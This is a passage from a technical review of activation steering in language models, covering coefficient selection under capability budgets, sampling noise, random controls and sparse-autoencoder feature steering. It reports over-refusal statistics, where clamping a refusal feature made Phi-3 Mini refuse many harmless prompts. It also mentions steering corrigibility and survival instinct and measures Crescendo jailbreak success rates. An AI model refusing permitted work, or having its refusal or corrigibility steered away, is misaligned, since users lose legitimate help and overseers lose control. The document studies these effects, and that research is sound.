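The engineer freezes the chosen layer, vector and coefficient, then runs the final test. The behavioural effect passes if the lower bound on the gain is above zero, and capability passes if the lower bound on every benchmark is again within the budget. If a coefficient of −1 now has a lower bound of −3.2 on HellaSwag, it fails the three-point budget, and the engineer should report that. Testing −0.5 on the same questions would turn the final test into another round of selection, so a second attempt needs new questions.

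Engineers who check capability only after choosing the coefficient can reject steering too early. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) selects the coefficient that best controls the behaviour, freezes it, and then tests capability and robustness. In the sweep above, that order selects −1.5, which exceeds a one-point limit on measured capability loss. The method then looks too damaging to capability, even though −1 lost less than a point on every benchmark. This order is useful for comparing methods at full effect, but it doesn't show how much of the behaviour an engineer could remove within a capability budget.

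### Results at one, three and five points

Raj tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with seven or eight billion parameters. He steered seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, preference for short-term reward and coordination with other AI systems. He could strengthen or suppress each behaviour in each model, so every budget required 56 choices from the same nine coefficients between −2 and 2.

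| Budget (points) | No steering chosen | Steering chosen | Passed both final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

These percentages exclude cases where the rule selected no steering. Across all 56 cases, a one-point budget produced a confirmed intervention in 16%, compared with 71% for a three-point budget and 77% for a five-point budget.

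Most failures were on the capability test. With a one-point budget, 23 of the 24 interventions passed the behavioural test, but only nine passed the capability test. With a three-point budget, 48 of 55 passed the behavioural test and 44 passed the capability test. Some of the behavioural failures may be due to small test sets, since the final test had only 68 questions on corrigibility and 82 on coordination with other AI systems.

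The behavioural gains carried over to new questions. Many interventions were chosen at more than one budget, leaving 109 distinct ones. Their average gain was 0.125 on the questions used to choose them and 0.124 on the new ones, and each intervention's two gains differed by 0.019 on average. A gain of 0.124 means the probability of the target answer moved by about 12 percentage points, for example from 0.69 to 0.57.

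The share of interventions that passed both tests varied by model. With a one-point budget, four of Mistral's five passed and none of Llama 2's three did. With a three-point budget, Mistral had the lowest rate, at eight of 14, and Qwen2.5 the highest, at 12 of 14. The one-point ranking is weak evidence because there were so few cases per model. All these figures combine interventions that strengthen a behaviour with ones that suppress it, so the rates for suppression alone may differ.

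### How sampling noise can sink a harmless push

At a one-point budget, a push that does no damage at all will often fail. Steering changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and the accuracy change is the difference between the two. If a share p of the answers flip, equally often in each direction on average, the true change is zero, but the measured change on n questions has a standard error of

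√(p/n)

With 1,500 questions and 15% of answers flipping, the standard error of the measured change is √(0.15/1,500) = 0.01, or one percentage point. The lower end of a 95% interval lies 1.96 standard errors below the measured change, so keeping it above −1 point requires the steered model to score at least 0.96 points higher than the unsteered one. If steering has no real effect on accuracy, the probability of this is about 17% on one benchmark and 0.5% on all of three independent benchmarks.

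*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses the same formula to plan comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In the public results collected for that paper, compression typically flipped about 14% of MMLU answers, but a weak steering vector may flip far fewer. The next table gives the chance that a harmless push passes on all three benchmarks, with 1,500 questions each.

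| Answers that flip | Standard error (points) | 1-point budget | 3-point budget | 5-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.37 | 48% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0.58 | 7% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 62% | over 99% |

A harmless push fails the one-point budget about half the time, even if only one answer in fifty flips. Raj's survival rate of 37.5% at that budget therefore doesn't prove that most of the interventions did real damage, and he acknowledges that the bounds may be responsible. Noise can also explain why the rule so often chose no steering, though his weakest push, with a coefficient of 0.5, may also have been too strong for some behaviours. If so, a finer sweep between 0 and 0.5 would help. With a five-point budget, noise almost never makes a harmless push fail on capability, so the 13 failures there more likely reflect real losses, or behavioural effects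 too small to confirm.

Testing on more questions helps, but halving the margin quadruples the number needed. Singh calculates that, for an 80% chance of confirming that a harmless change stays within the margin on MMLU, an engineer needs 962 questions for a three-point margin and 8,656 for a one-point margin. This calculation uses a slightly less strict bound than Raj's. ARC-Challenge has only 2,590 questions, so an engineer cannot confirm a one-point budget on it if close to 14% of the answers flip.

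Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question, as the bootstrap above does, which can reduce noise. If two models each score 70% on separate sets of 1,500 questions, the standard error of their difference is 1.7 points. It falls to 0.58 points if both answer the same 1,500 questions and 5% of answers flip. Miller also recommends scoring the probability of the correct answer when the model answers immediately. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 then counts as a change of 0.02, whereas right-or-wrong scoring, which Raj used for capability, may count it as a lost answer.

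Noise can also cause a harmful push to pass, and testing more coefficients makes this more likely. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives the example of 50 ineffective changes to a system, each with a 1% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. In a steering sweep, a coefficient whose true capability loss equals the budget has about a 2.5% chance of passing, so with four such coefficients the chance that at least one passes could reach 10%.

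The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of coefficients, which keeps the overall risk at 2.5% but makes every bound more conservative. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The engineer sets the order before seeing the results, tests one coefficient at a time at the full 2.5% level, and stops at the first failure. A wrong approval can then occur only if the first coefficient whose true capability loss exceeds the budget passes by chance, so the overall risk remains 2.5%. For steering, it makes sense to test from weak to strong, because weak pushes usually reduce capability less. However, an unlucky failure at a weak coefficient ends the sweep. In the flattery example with a three-point budget, −0.5 and −1 pass, −1.5 fails, and the choice is still −1.

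### Matched random controls

To rule out a general disturbance, Raj compared each of the 109 interventions with three kinds of control, using 20 directions of each kind.

For the first control, he replaced the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. Vectors of the same length can still affect the model's output by different amounts, so for the second control he adjusted each random vector's coefficient until it changed next-token probabilities about as much as the real intervention did. He measured that change by Kullback–Leibler divergence on 48 prompts about the six other behaviours and accepted a match within 10%. For the third control, he kept the contrastive pairs but swapped the positive and negative examples in each pair with a probability of one half before averaging.

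All three kinds of control had almost no effect on average. Out of 109 interventions, the real vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls in 105 when the controls were random vectors of equal length, 92 when they were vectors matched on divergence, and 79 when they came from shuffled pairs. With only 20 controls per intervention, these counts are a rough guide, not formal significance tests.

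The lower count for shuffled pairs may be due more to the control than to the steering vectors. Suppose two pairs have differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), which average to (1, 0). If the shuffle swaps neither pair, it gives the original vector, and if it swaps both, it gives the reverse. It gives an unrelated vector, (0, 0.2) or (0, −0.2), only if it swaps exactly one. Half of the shuffled vectors therefore still lie along the original line. Their effects cancel in the average, but an individual one can steer as well as the real vector.

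*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared shuffled and random vectors with a real steering vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. A quarter of the 320 shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one, and the four that outperformed it all had similarities above 0.8. Ordinary random vectors were almost at right angles to it. Random vectors are therefore easy to beat, while shuffled ones may contain much of the direction being tested. The paper recommends reporting the cosine similarities alongside the result, which requires no further model runs.

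*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares the sycophancy score under the steering vector with the average score under ten random vectors at each coefficient. It chooses the coefficient with the largest difference in the intended direction, then keeps that coefficient fixed and tests it on questions, 85% to 88% of which are new. Choosing the coefficient this way favours effects that random vectors don't produce, but it ignores damage to the model, so it still needs a capability limit.

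### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

The budget covers only the benchmarks in the rule, so Raj's operating points for the three-point budget could still lose an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K. Only 14 of the 56 cases showed a drop that was clear on its own, but with 64 problems, a real loss of ten points would often go undetected. If 20% of the answers flip, the standard error is about 5.5 points and the 95% interval is about ±11 points. The other 42 cases are weak evidence that capability was preserved.

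The average is more reliable than any single case, but less reliable than 56 separate experiments would be, because every case used the same 64 problems. It may also combine a few severe losses with many small ones. Stronger pushes tended to cause larger losses, with a correlation of 0.71 between the loss and the push's strength relative to the residual stream.

Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by an average of 6.63%. The test scored 32,768 tokens for each model, enough to detect small changes, and the rise tended to be larger for stronger pushes, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Adding perplexity to a sweep is therefore useful and takes little compute. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a related rule, which excludes strengths at which the text clearly degenerates, then maximises the effect within a limit on cross-entropy. But a 6.63% rise looks mild beside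 a ten-point loss in mathematics, so a limit on perplexity cannot replace a reasoning test.

An engineer who needs to preserve the model's reasoning should add GSM8K to the protected benchmarks and use far more than 64 problems. Singh's figures for compressed models suggest about 1,200 problems for a margin of two points, or roughly 530 for three. Each problem takes much longer than a multiple-choice question because the model has to write out a solution.

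The behavioural effects also carried over unevenly to free text. Raj gave each model 24 prompts per behaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the responses from 0 to 4 with the source model and intervention hidden.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering both raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it did not increase them, and hallucination rose slightly either way. The judge's ratings were not checked against human ones, so small differences deserve little weight.

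The change from picking an answer to writing one seems a more likely cause of the hallucination result than unfamiliar subject matter. The same vectors worked in seven of eight cases on 150 two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions that he had not used to build or choose the vectors. Subject matter did affect the sycophancy vectors. When he built them from questions about language-processing research and tested them on politics, or the reverse, they kept a median of 46.5% of their effect, counting only the cases with a clear effect on the original subject.

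In free text, the steered Llama 3.1 also sometimes ran on too long, a failure that multiple-choice tests cannot show. It was still writing after 4,096 tokens on seven of 24 prompts with the refusal vector subtracted, and on five of 24 with the hallucination vector added. Both interventions had met the three-point budget during selection. To keep the comparison fair, Raj excluded the 12 affected prompts under all three conditions, so the scores in the table leave out some of the worst responses.

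### Searching layers and coefficients together

Because the procedure fixes the layer before it considers capability, it finds the best coefficient at that layer rather than the best combination of layer and coefficient. Suppose the strongest push at layer 13 reduces flattery by 20 points but lowers accuracy by six, and the best push within a three-point accuracy budget reduces flattery by ten. At layer 16, the strongest push reduces flattery by only 17 points but lowers accuracy by two. Choosing the layer on behaviour alone selects layer 13 and a ten-point reduction, although a 17-point reduction is possible at layer 16 within the same budget. Raj states that he did not optimise layer and coefficient together, so his results may understate how far a model can be steered for a given loss of capability.

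The time a joint search takes depends on the kind of test, and for multiple-choice tests a nine-layer search is practical. At a single layer, testing 4,418 selection questions at eight non-zero coefficients requires about 35,000 question runs per behaviour. Repeating them at all nine layers near the best one would take about 318,000 runs, and at all 32 layers of a Llama model about 1.13 million. If a graphics processor handled 50 questions a second, these searches would take 12 minutes, 1.8 hours and 6.3 hours. HellaSwag would add some time because the model has to read several endings per question. An engineer interested only in suppression could test half as many coefficients in half the time.

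Generating and judging free text takes much longer. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) needed about 4.5 minutes for 100 responses from Gemma 3 27B at one setting. Testing nine coefficients at each of the model's 62 layers would take about 42 hours for one behaviour. They instead used an optimiser that chooses each new setting from earlier results, and limited it to 50 trials, which would take just under four hours.

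They shortened the search further by ranking layers by how closely the differences between contrasting examples agreed in direction at the last token of the prompt. Across 20 behaviours and three models, searching only the 15 best-ranked layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score barely changed on average, but it fell noticeably in eight of the 60 model-behaviour combinations, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. The score came from a judge's ratings of responses and included no test of knowledge or reasoning, so the shortcut might exclude layers where steering does less damage to those abilities.

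Using fewer responses to compare settings is riskier. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) searches two layers and five coefficients together and picks the setting with the strongest effect among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. It then refines the coefficient in steps of 0.1. It judges each setting on only five questions, so luck could easily decide between neighbouring coefficients.

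A larger search also gives harmful settings more chances to pass. Nine layers and four negative coefficients make 36 candidates, which have no natural order from safe to risky, as fixed-sequence testing needs. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, solve this by splitting the selection questions in two and using one part to find the Pareto frontier and rank its members by how likely they are to meet the limits. They then test the ranked candidates in order on the other part, stopping at the first failure. They developed the method to make language models run faster, but it needs only a set of candidate settings and measurable losses.

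An engineer could screen all 36 steering candidates on 1,200 of the 4,418 questions, then test the five most promising on the remaining 3,218. That takes about 59,000 question runs, compared with 159,000 for testing every candidate on every question. The confidence interval is wider, however, because each benchmark has only about 1,070 questions left for the final test. If 5% of answers flip, the standard error rises from 0.58 to 0.68 points. This matters little for a three-point budget, but it makes a one-point budget even harder to meet.

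## What steering single features has gained and cost

Steering with single features from sparse autoencoders has not consistently preserved capability. It might be expected to do less damage than the averaged vectors in all of Raj's interventions, because a feature often matches a single concept, while an averaged vector can pick up more than the target behaviour. Three studies measured both the change in behaviour and the loss of capability. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, accuracy held up within a limited range of steering strengths. In the other two, on Microsoft and Meta models, MMLU accuracy fell by 9 to 33 points, while Raj allowed a drop of at most five.

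### Steady accuracy with changes in other biases

With Anthropic's 29 features, the model kept most of its MMLU accuracy at steering factors from −5 to 5, and the range was similar for PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. The researchers were surprised that such different features shared the same limits. They added a multiple of each feature's direction to the residual stream, as with any steering vector, rather than clamping the features.

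Within this range they measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about nine characteristics, such as age, disability and gender. Steering with a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" at a factor of 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, the age score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, and the model answered as accurately as before. A feature for neutrality and impartiality also tended to lower all nine scores, but it may have reduced accuracy slightly. The researchers singled out these two features after seeing the results for all 29, and they sampled only ten answers per question, which made the results noisy, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new questions.

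Other features changed biases that their labels did not mention. One was active on discussions of gender bias, and raising its factor from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. Over the same range, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. The immigration feature changed the anti-immigration share by only 3.9 points. All these changes occurred where MMLU accuracy was steady, so a capability test would not have revealed them.

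### A refusal feature that lowered accuracy

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen Phi-3 Mini's refusal of harmful requests. Phi-3 Mini is a small Microsoft model that had already gone through extensive safety training. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the model's sixth layer.

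To find candidate features, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded the features, fewer than 100, that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then clamped the candidates' activations to 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, including many written as jailbreaks. Several features increased refusals, and they chose the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

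In the main experiment, they clamped this feature to 10 or 12 on every prompt. They compared this with two alternatives: a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before responding, and attention steering, which makes 64 of the model's attention heads focus on that system prompt. The next table gives their results in percent. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The multi-turn attacks used Crescendo, a jailbreak that spreads a harmful request over a conversation.

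| Option | Harmful prompts refused (WildGuard) | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused (WildGuard) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58.3 | 55.9 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 29.4 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 67.7 | 56.4 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Clamping to 10 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
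| Clamping to 12 | 96.0 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Clamping the feature to 10 raised refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts by 32 points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. This seems to have made the model more likely to refuse any prompt, without helping it tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 did more harm than good. Refusals of harmful prompts rose by five points and the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by ten, but refusals of harmless WildGuard prompts rose by 28 points, MMLU accuracy fell by 23 and GSM8K accuracy fell by 34. If the loss grew with the square of the clamp value, the 10.2 points lost on MMLU at 10 would become 14.7 points at 12. The actual loss was 32.8 points, so the quadratic approximation probably does not hold at 12.

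Refusals do not explain the steered Phi-3 Mini's lower benchmark scores, since O'Brien and colleagues found none in its answers. In the experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, suppressing a refusal feature restored most of the lost accuracy. On MMLU, the steered Phi-3 Mini picked answer C far more often than the other letters, and its accuracy fell in every broad subject area, including mathematics.

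Amplifying a feature unrelated to refusal also reduced accuracy, sometimes even more. This feature made the model discuss Western philosophy whatever the prompt. In one response, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

Clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B had similar effects. Refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80% and refusals of harmless ones from 3% to 12%, while accuracy fell from 68% to 59% on MMLU and from 79% to 61% on GSM8K. The paper reports 60.65% for both GSM8K accuracy and false refusals on XSTest, so one of these figures may be a copying error.

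### How the choice of measures changes the frontier

The Phi-3 Mini results show how much a Pareto analysis depends on its measures. Suppose an engineer measures behaviour by refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts and capability by MMLU. The options, from fewest refusals to most, are no intervention, the system prompt, clamping to 10, attention steering and clamping to 12. MMLU accuracy falls at every step, so none dominates another and all five are on the Pareto frontier. An engineer willing to accept a loss of up to three points on MMLU would choose the system prompt, while one willing to accept up to eleven would clamp to 10.

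If the engineer measures behaviour by multi-turn attacks instead, the system prompt beats both clamped settings on behaviour and accuracy. With the system prompt, 29.4% of attacks succeed and MMLU accuracy is 68.0%. The corresponding figures are 42.7% and 58.6% for clamping to 10, and 32.6% and 36.0% for clamping to 12. The system prompt also beats attention steering on both measures. The unsteered model beats the system prompt only on MMLU, by 0.8 points. On GSM8K, the system prompt is one point ahead of the unsteered model, so if GSM8K replaces MMLU, no other option does better than the system prompt on either measure.

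Adding over-refusal as a third measure leads to opposite conclusions on the two tests of it. On XSTest, the model refuses 55.2% of harmless prompts with the system prompt, 36.4% with the feature clamped to 10 and 45.6% with it clamped to 12. Both clamped settings beat the system prompt on this measure, so they return to the frontier. On WildGuard's harmless prompts, the system prompt causes far fewer refusals than either clamped setting, so it still dominates both.

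| Measure of behaviour | Measure of capability | Measure of over-refusal | Options on the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard refusals | MMLU | none | all five |
| Multi-turn attacks | MMLU | none | no intervention, system prompt |
| Multi-turn attacks | GSM8K | none | system prompt |
| Multi-turn attacks | MMLU | XSTest | no intervention, system prompt, clamping to 10, clamping to 12 |
| Multi-turn attacks | MMLU | WildGuard | no intervention, system prompt |

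The model and the five options are the same in every row. Whether steering this feature is efficient depends on which attacks the engineer is worried about and which harmless requests users will make. An engineer should therefore choose the measures before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to unintentionally pick the combination that favours a preferred method.

The multi-turn averages also hide differences among the five topics. With the system prompt, 8% of attacks succeeded on malware and 7% on writing a manifesto, compared with 40% and 43% when the feature was clamped to 12. On Molotov cocktails, the ranking reversed, with 97% of attacks succeeding under the system prompt and 45% under clamping. Someone concerned mainly with instructions for weapons could reasonably prefer clamping. However, O'Brien and colleagues had found the feature in a refusal to explain Molotov cocktails,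 so clamping may do unusually well on that topic. Excluding it, the average success rate is 13% with the system prompt and 29% with clamping to 12.

### Lost accuracy when steering several features at once

In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that chooses features automatically. Auto Steer takes a description such as "be funny" and generates examples with and without that behaviour. It then finds features that distinguish the examples and optimises a target activation for each one. It returns a small set of edits, so it can change several features together, unlike the interventions on Claude and Phi-3 Mini.

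The experiment tested 14 descriptions, including humorous, professional, concise, empathetic and misleading, on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each description, the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, writing out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated the responses for the requested behaviour and for coherence on five-point scales. The comparison included prompting, which added the description to the question, and prompting combined with Auto Steer.

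| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No intervention | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 |
| 8B | Prompting | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2 |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9 |
| 70B | No intervention | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5 |
| 70B | Prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9 |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |
| 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0 |

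Auto Steer produced more of the requested behaviour than prompting, but its accuracy was about 20 points lower on the 8B model and 13 points lower on the 70B model. On the 8B model, combining Auto Steer with prompting scored better than Auto Steer alone on behaviour, accuracy and coherence. On the 70B model, the combination preserved more accuracy and coherence than Auto Steer alone but produced less of the behaviour, so both are on the Pareto frontier.

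Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. On the 70B model, however, prompting preserved accuracy but raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 points. The gain was small partly because the averages include behaviours that the models already showed. For example, answers to exam questions scored 4.9 for professionalism without any intervention, which left little room for improvement.

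The largest accuracy losses came from steering towards behaviours that rarely appear in exam answers. Without intervention, the 8B model's answers scored 1.0 for humour. Auto Steer made them much funnier, but accuracy fell to 32.2%. Steering the model to be educational and accessible reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about the level of guessing. With steering for concise answers, accuracy was 60.8%. These accuracy figures do not separate lost knowledge from incoherent text, because answers without the required tag counted as wrong and incoherent responses often lacked it.

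Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, the setting most users would try first. Weaker steering might have kept most of the effect with a much smaller loss of capability. Because they tested only one strength for each behaviour, their results cannot show the strongest effect possible within a given limit on capability loss.

### Why a feature's label need not predict its effect

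A sparse autoencoder's encoder determines when a feature is active, and its decoder supplies the direction d that steering adds to the residual stream. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active, so the label describes what the encoder detects. The effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to d, which those passages may not reveal. Anthropic therefore saw no inherent reason for what activates a feature to match the effect of steering with it.

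Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two features that seemed to represent green. Both were active on the same word when a model read a question about the colour of grass, and both directly favoured words related to green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

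The difference became clear from the later features each one influenced. The feature that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other fed into features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. Both features were about green, but an engineer could not tell from that description alone which one to steer.

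To test whether such connections help in general, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the correct feature's position from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5. When Claude was given only the passages on which each feature was most active, the average was 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Adding the words each feature favoured lowered it to 0.446, and adding the later features as well lowered it to 0.355. The groups were deliberately made up of features that were hard to tell apart, so passages may be more useful in an ordinary search. The results are also preliminary, and even the best score reflects many wrong guesses.

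A label also does not specify the steering strength. Hewitt's vector steers for a different task at each of four strengths, which shows that some directions have effects that a single label cannot describe.

### Choosing features by their effects

If labels are unreliable, an autoencoder whose features are easy to interpret may not be a good one for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* by training 90 autoencoders on three models with two to nine billion parameters. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe each feature and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They scored steering with the *AxBench* harmonic mean of concept, instruction and fluency ratings, which runs from 0 to 2.

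They found a Kendall's τ of 0.30 between the two rankings. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The more interpretable of two autoencoders was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. For each feature they computed

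ΔC = log p − log p′

where p is the highest next-token probability without the intervention and p′ is the highest with it. If amplifying a feature lowers this probability from 0.6 to 0.2, ΔC is 1.1. If it raises it from 0.6 to 0.9, ΔC is −0.41. They favoured features with large changes in either direction and kept the best-performing subset for each autoencoder. The test needs one ordinary run and one run with the feature amplified.

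They compared this with the output score, an earlier method by Arad and colleagues that tests whether amplifying a feature makes its characteristic words more likely. For example, amplifying a feature for cake should make words such as "cake" more likely.

| Model | All features | Selected by output score | Selected by ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
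| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Both selection methods steered much better than using features without selection. The paper reports that ΔC beat the output score by 52.5% on average, but that number is the difference between their percentage gains over unselected features. Dividing the ΔC scores in the table by the output-score results gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. Keeping the best of several subsets may also have raised the scores by chance.

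Among features selected by effect, the correlation between interpretability and steering almost disappeared, with Kendall's τ falling to 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.22). Interpretability scores therefore give engineers who select features this way little help in choosing between autoencoders.

A large ΔC means that amplifying the feature strongly affects the next token. That effect can also damage knowledge or reasoning, which the *AxBench* score does not test, so a large ΔC is not evidence that steering with the feature preserves capability. ΔC is most useful for ruling out features that do very little, and the engineer still has to measure accuracy for the rest.

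### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to identify features with few side effects before steering with them. He measured the stability and collateral of a small push along each feature's direction, for 300 features in each of four models, from the small GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. Stability is high when the push changes the next-token scores in a similar way in different contexts. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the token scores.

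The predictors can be computed without steering the model. They included how close a feature's direction is to other features' directions, how often the feature is active together with them, and how strongly its direction affects the token scores when applied directly. Closeness matters because a push along one direction also moves the activation along any direction that overlaps with it. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of 4 along the first is also a push of 2 along the second.

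Duan trained a regression model on some of the measured features and used it to rank the others. Across the four models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured collateral ranged from 0.38 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.63 in Llama. Duan also steered the features ranked best and worst on new text. In Llama, the features ranked best caused 26% less collateral per unit of effect than those ranked worst, but they were not significantly more stable. In GPT-2, they were better on both measures. In Pythia, a small research model, only stability was clearly better, and in Gemma, only collateral was, and only slightly.

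No single property worked in every model. Closeness to other features best predicted collateral damage in GPT-2, while direct effect on token scores best predicted it in Llama. An engineer would therefore have to steer a few hundred features to train the regression before it could save work on the rest. That makes sense for a large dictionary that someone will use repeatedly, but hardly for choosing among ten features.

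Collateral is also only an indirect measure of lost capability. Many later features could change without altering any answers, while a change in one important feature could make a calculation wrong. Duan steered only the last token of short passages, mostly at one strength, and did not test accuracy on benchmarks. The ranking could still help an engineer decide which features to run slower tests on first.

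### Single neurons as steering vectors

Training an autoencoder may be unnecessary if the model already contains usable directions. Each neuron in a layer's small neural network multiplies a fixed output vector by its current activation and adds the result to the residual stream. An engineer can take that vector directly from the weights and steer with it.

Researchers had mostly avoided neurons because one neuron can be active on several unrelated kinds of input. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

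A description of the inputs that activate a neuron can miss its effect on the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" when the model is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel, and also when the subject is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs does not mention John. The neuron also promotes the name through negative activations, which add the reverse of its output vector. Adding the vector itself to strengthen "John" would therefore have the opposite effect, so engineers need to test the sign of a neuron's vector as well as its meaning.

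Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neuron output vectors steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automatic descriptions, and readouts of what their outputs contribute. This required no labelled examples or additional training, so neurons are an easy source of candidate vectors. Vectors that steer a behaviour equally well may still reduce capability by different amounts, so a neuron's vector needs the same capability tests as any other steering vector.

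### How much of the cost comes from the way features were used

O'Brien and colleagues might have done less damage with a better feature, so their results do not prove that steering features inherently harms capability. They searched one small dictionary at one layer, using a single refusal, and chose the feature that most strongly affected refusals of harmful prompts, without considering accuracy. They would therefore have passed over any refusal feature that had a weaker effect per unit of clamping but barely affected mathematics. The work on selection makes such a feature plausible, since features with similar labels can differ greatly in their effects and in how many later features they disturb.

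Constant clamping probably added to the loss. When the refusal feature is inactive, clamping it to 12 adds 12 times its direction to the activation, so arithmetic problems received the same steering that was meant for requests about weapons. Clamping can also weaken the signal to refuse. This would happen if the feature's natural activation on a harmful request were 15 and it was clamped to 12. For this reason, Duan added a fixed amount instead of clamping.

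In Anthropic's experiments, many features had little effect on accuracy at moderate steering factors, which supports the view that strength and method matter. The experiments steered the user's question as well as the response. The researchers suggest that steering only the response would be more precise, and that multiplying already active features might avoid combinations the model would never normally produce.

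Better feature selection is unlikely to prevent all of the loss of capability. Auto Steer chose its features by comparing examples and optimised their values, yet accuracy still fell sharply at its default strength. The features that Wang and colleagues selected steered at least twice as well as unselected ones but still scored no more than 0.40 out of 2. A fairer test of the refusal features would adjust each one until the model refuses the same share of harmful prompts, then compare accuracy and false refusals. If MMLU accuracy fell by about ten points with every feature, feature choice would no longer be a convincing explanation for the loss.

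The largest losses in these studies came from amplifying features, even where the aim was to suppress harmful answers. To suppress a behaviour such as flattery, an engineer can instead clamp a feature to zero, which leaves the activation unchanged wherever the feature is inactive. The losses from amplification are therefore weak evidence of how much capability clamping would lose. The difficulty is finding a feature that causes flattery, rather than one that is merely active when flattery appears. The two green features suggest a simple test, in which an engineer suppresses each candidate separately on prompts that normally produce flattery and keeps only those whose suppression reduces it.

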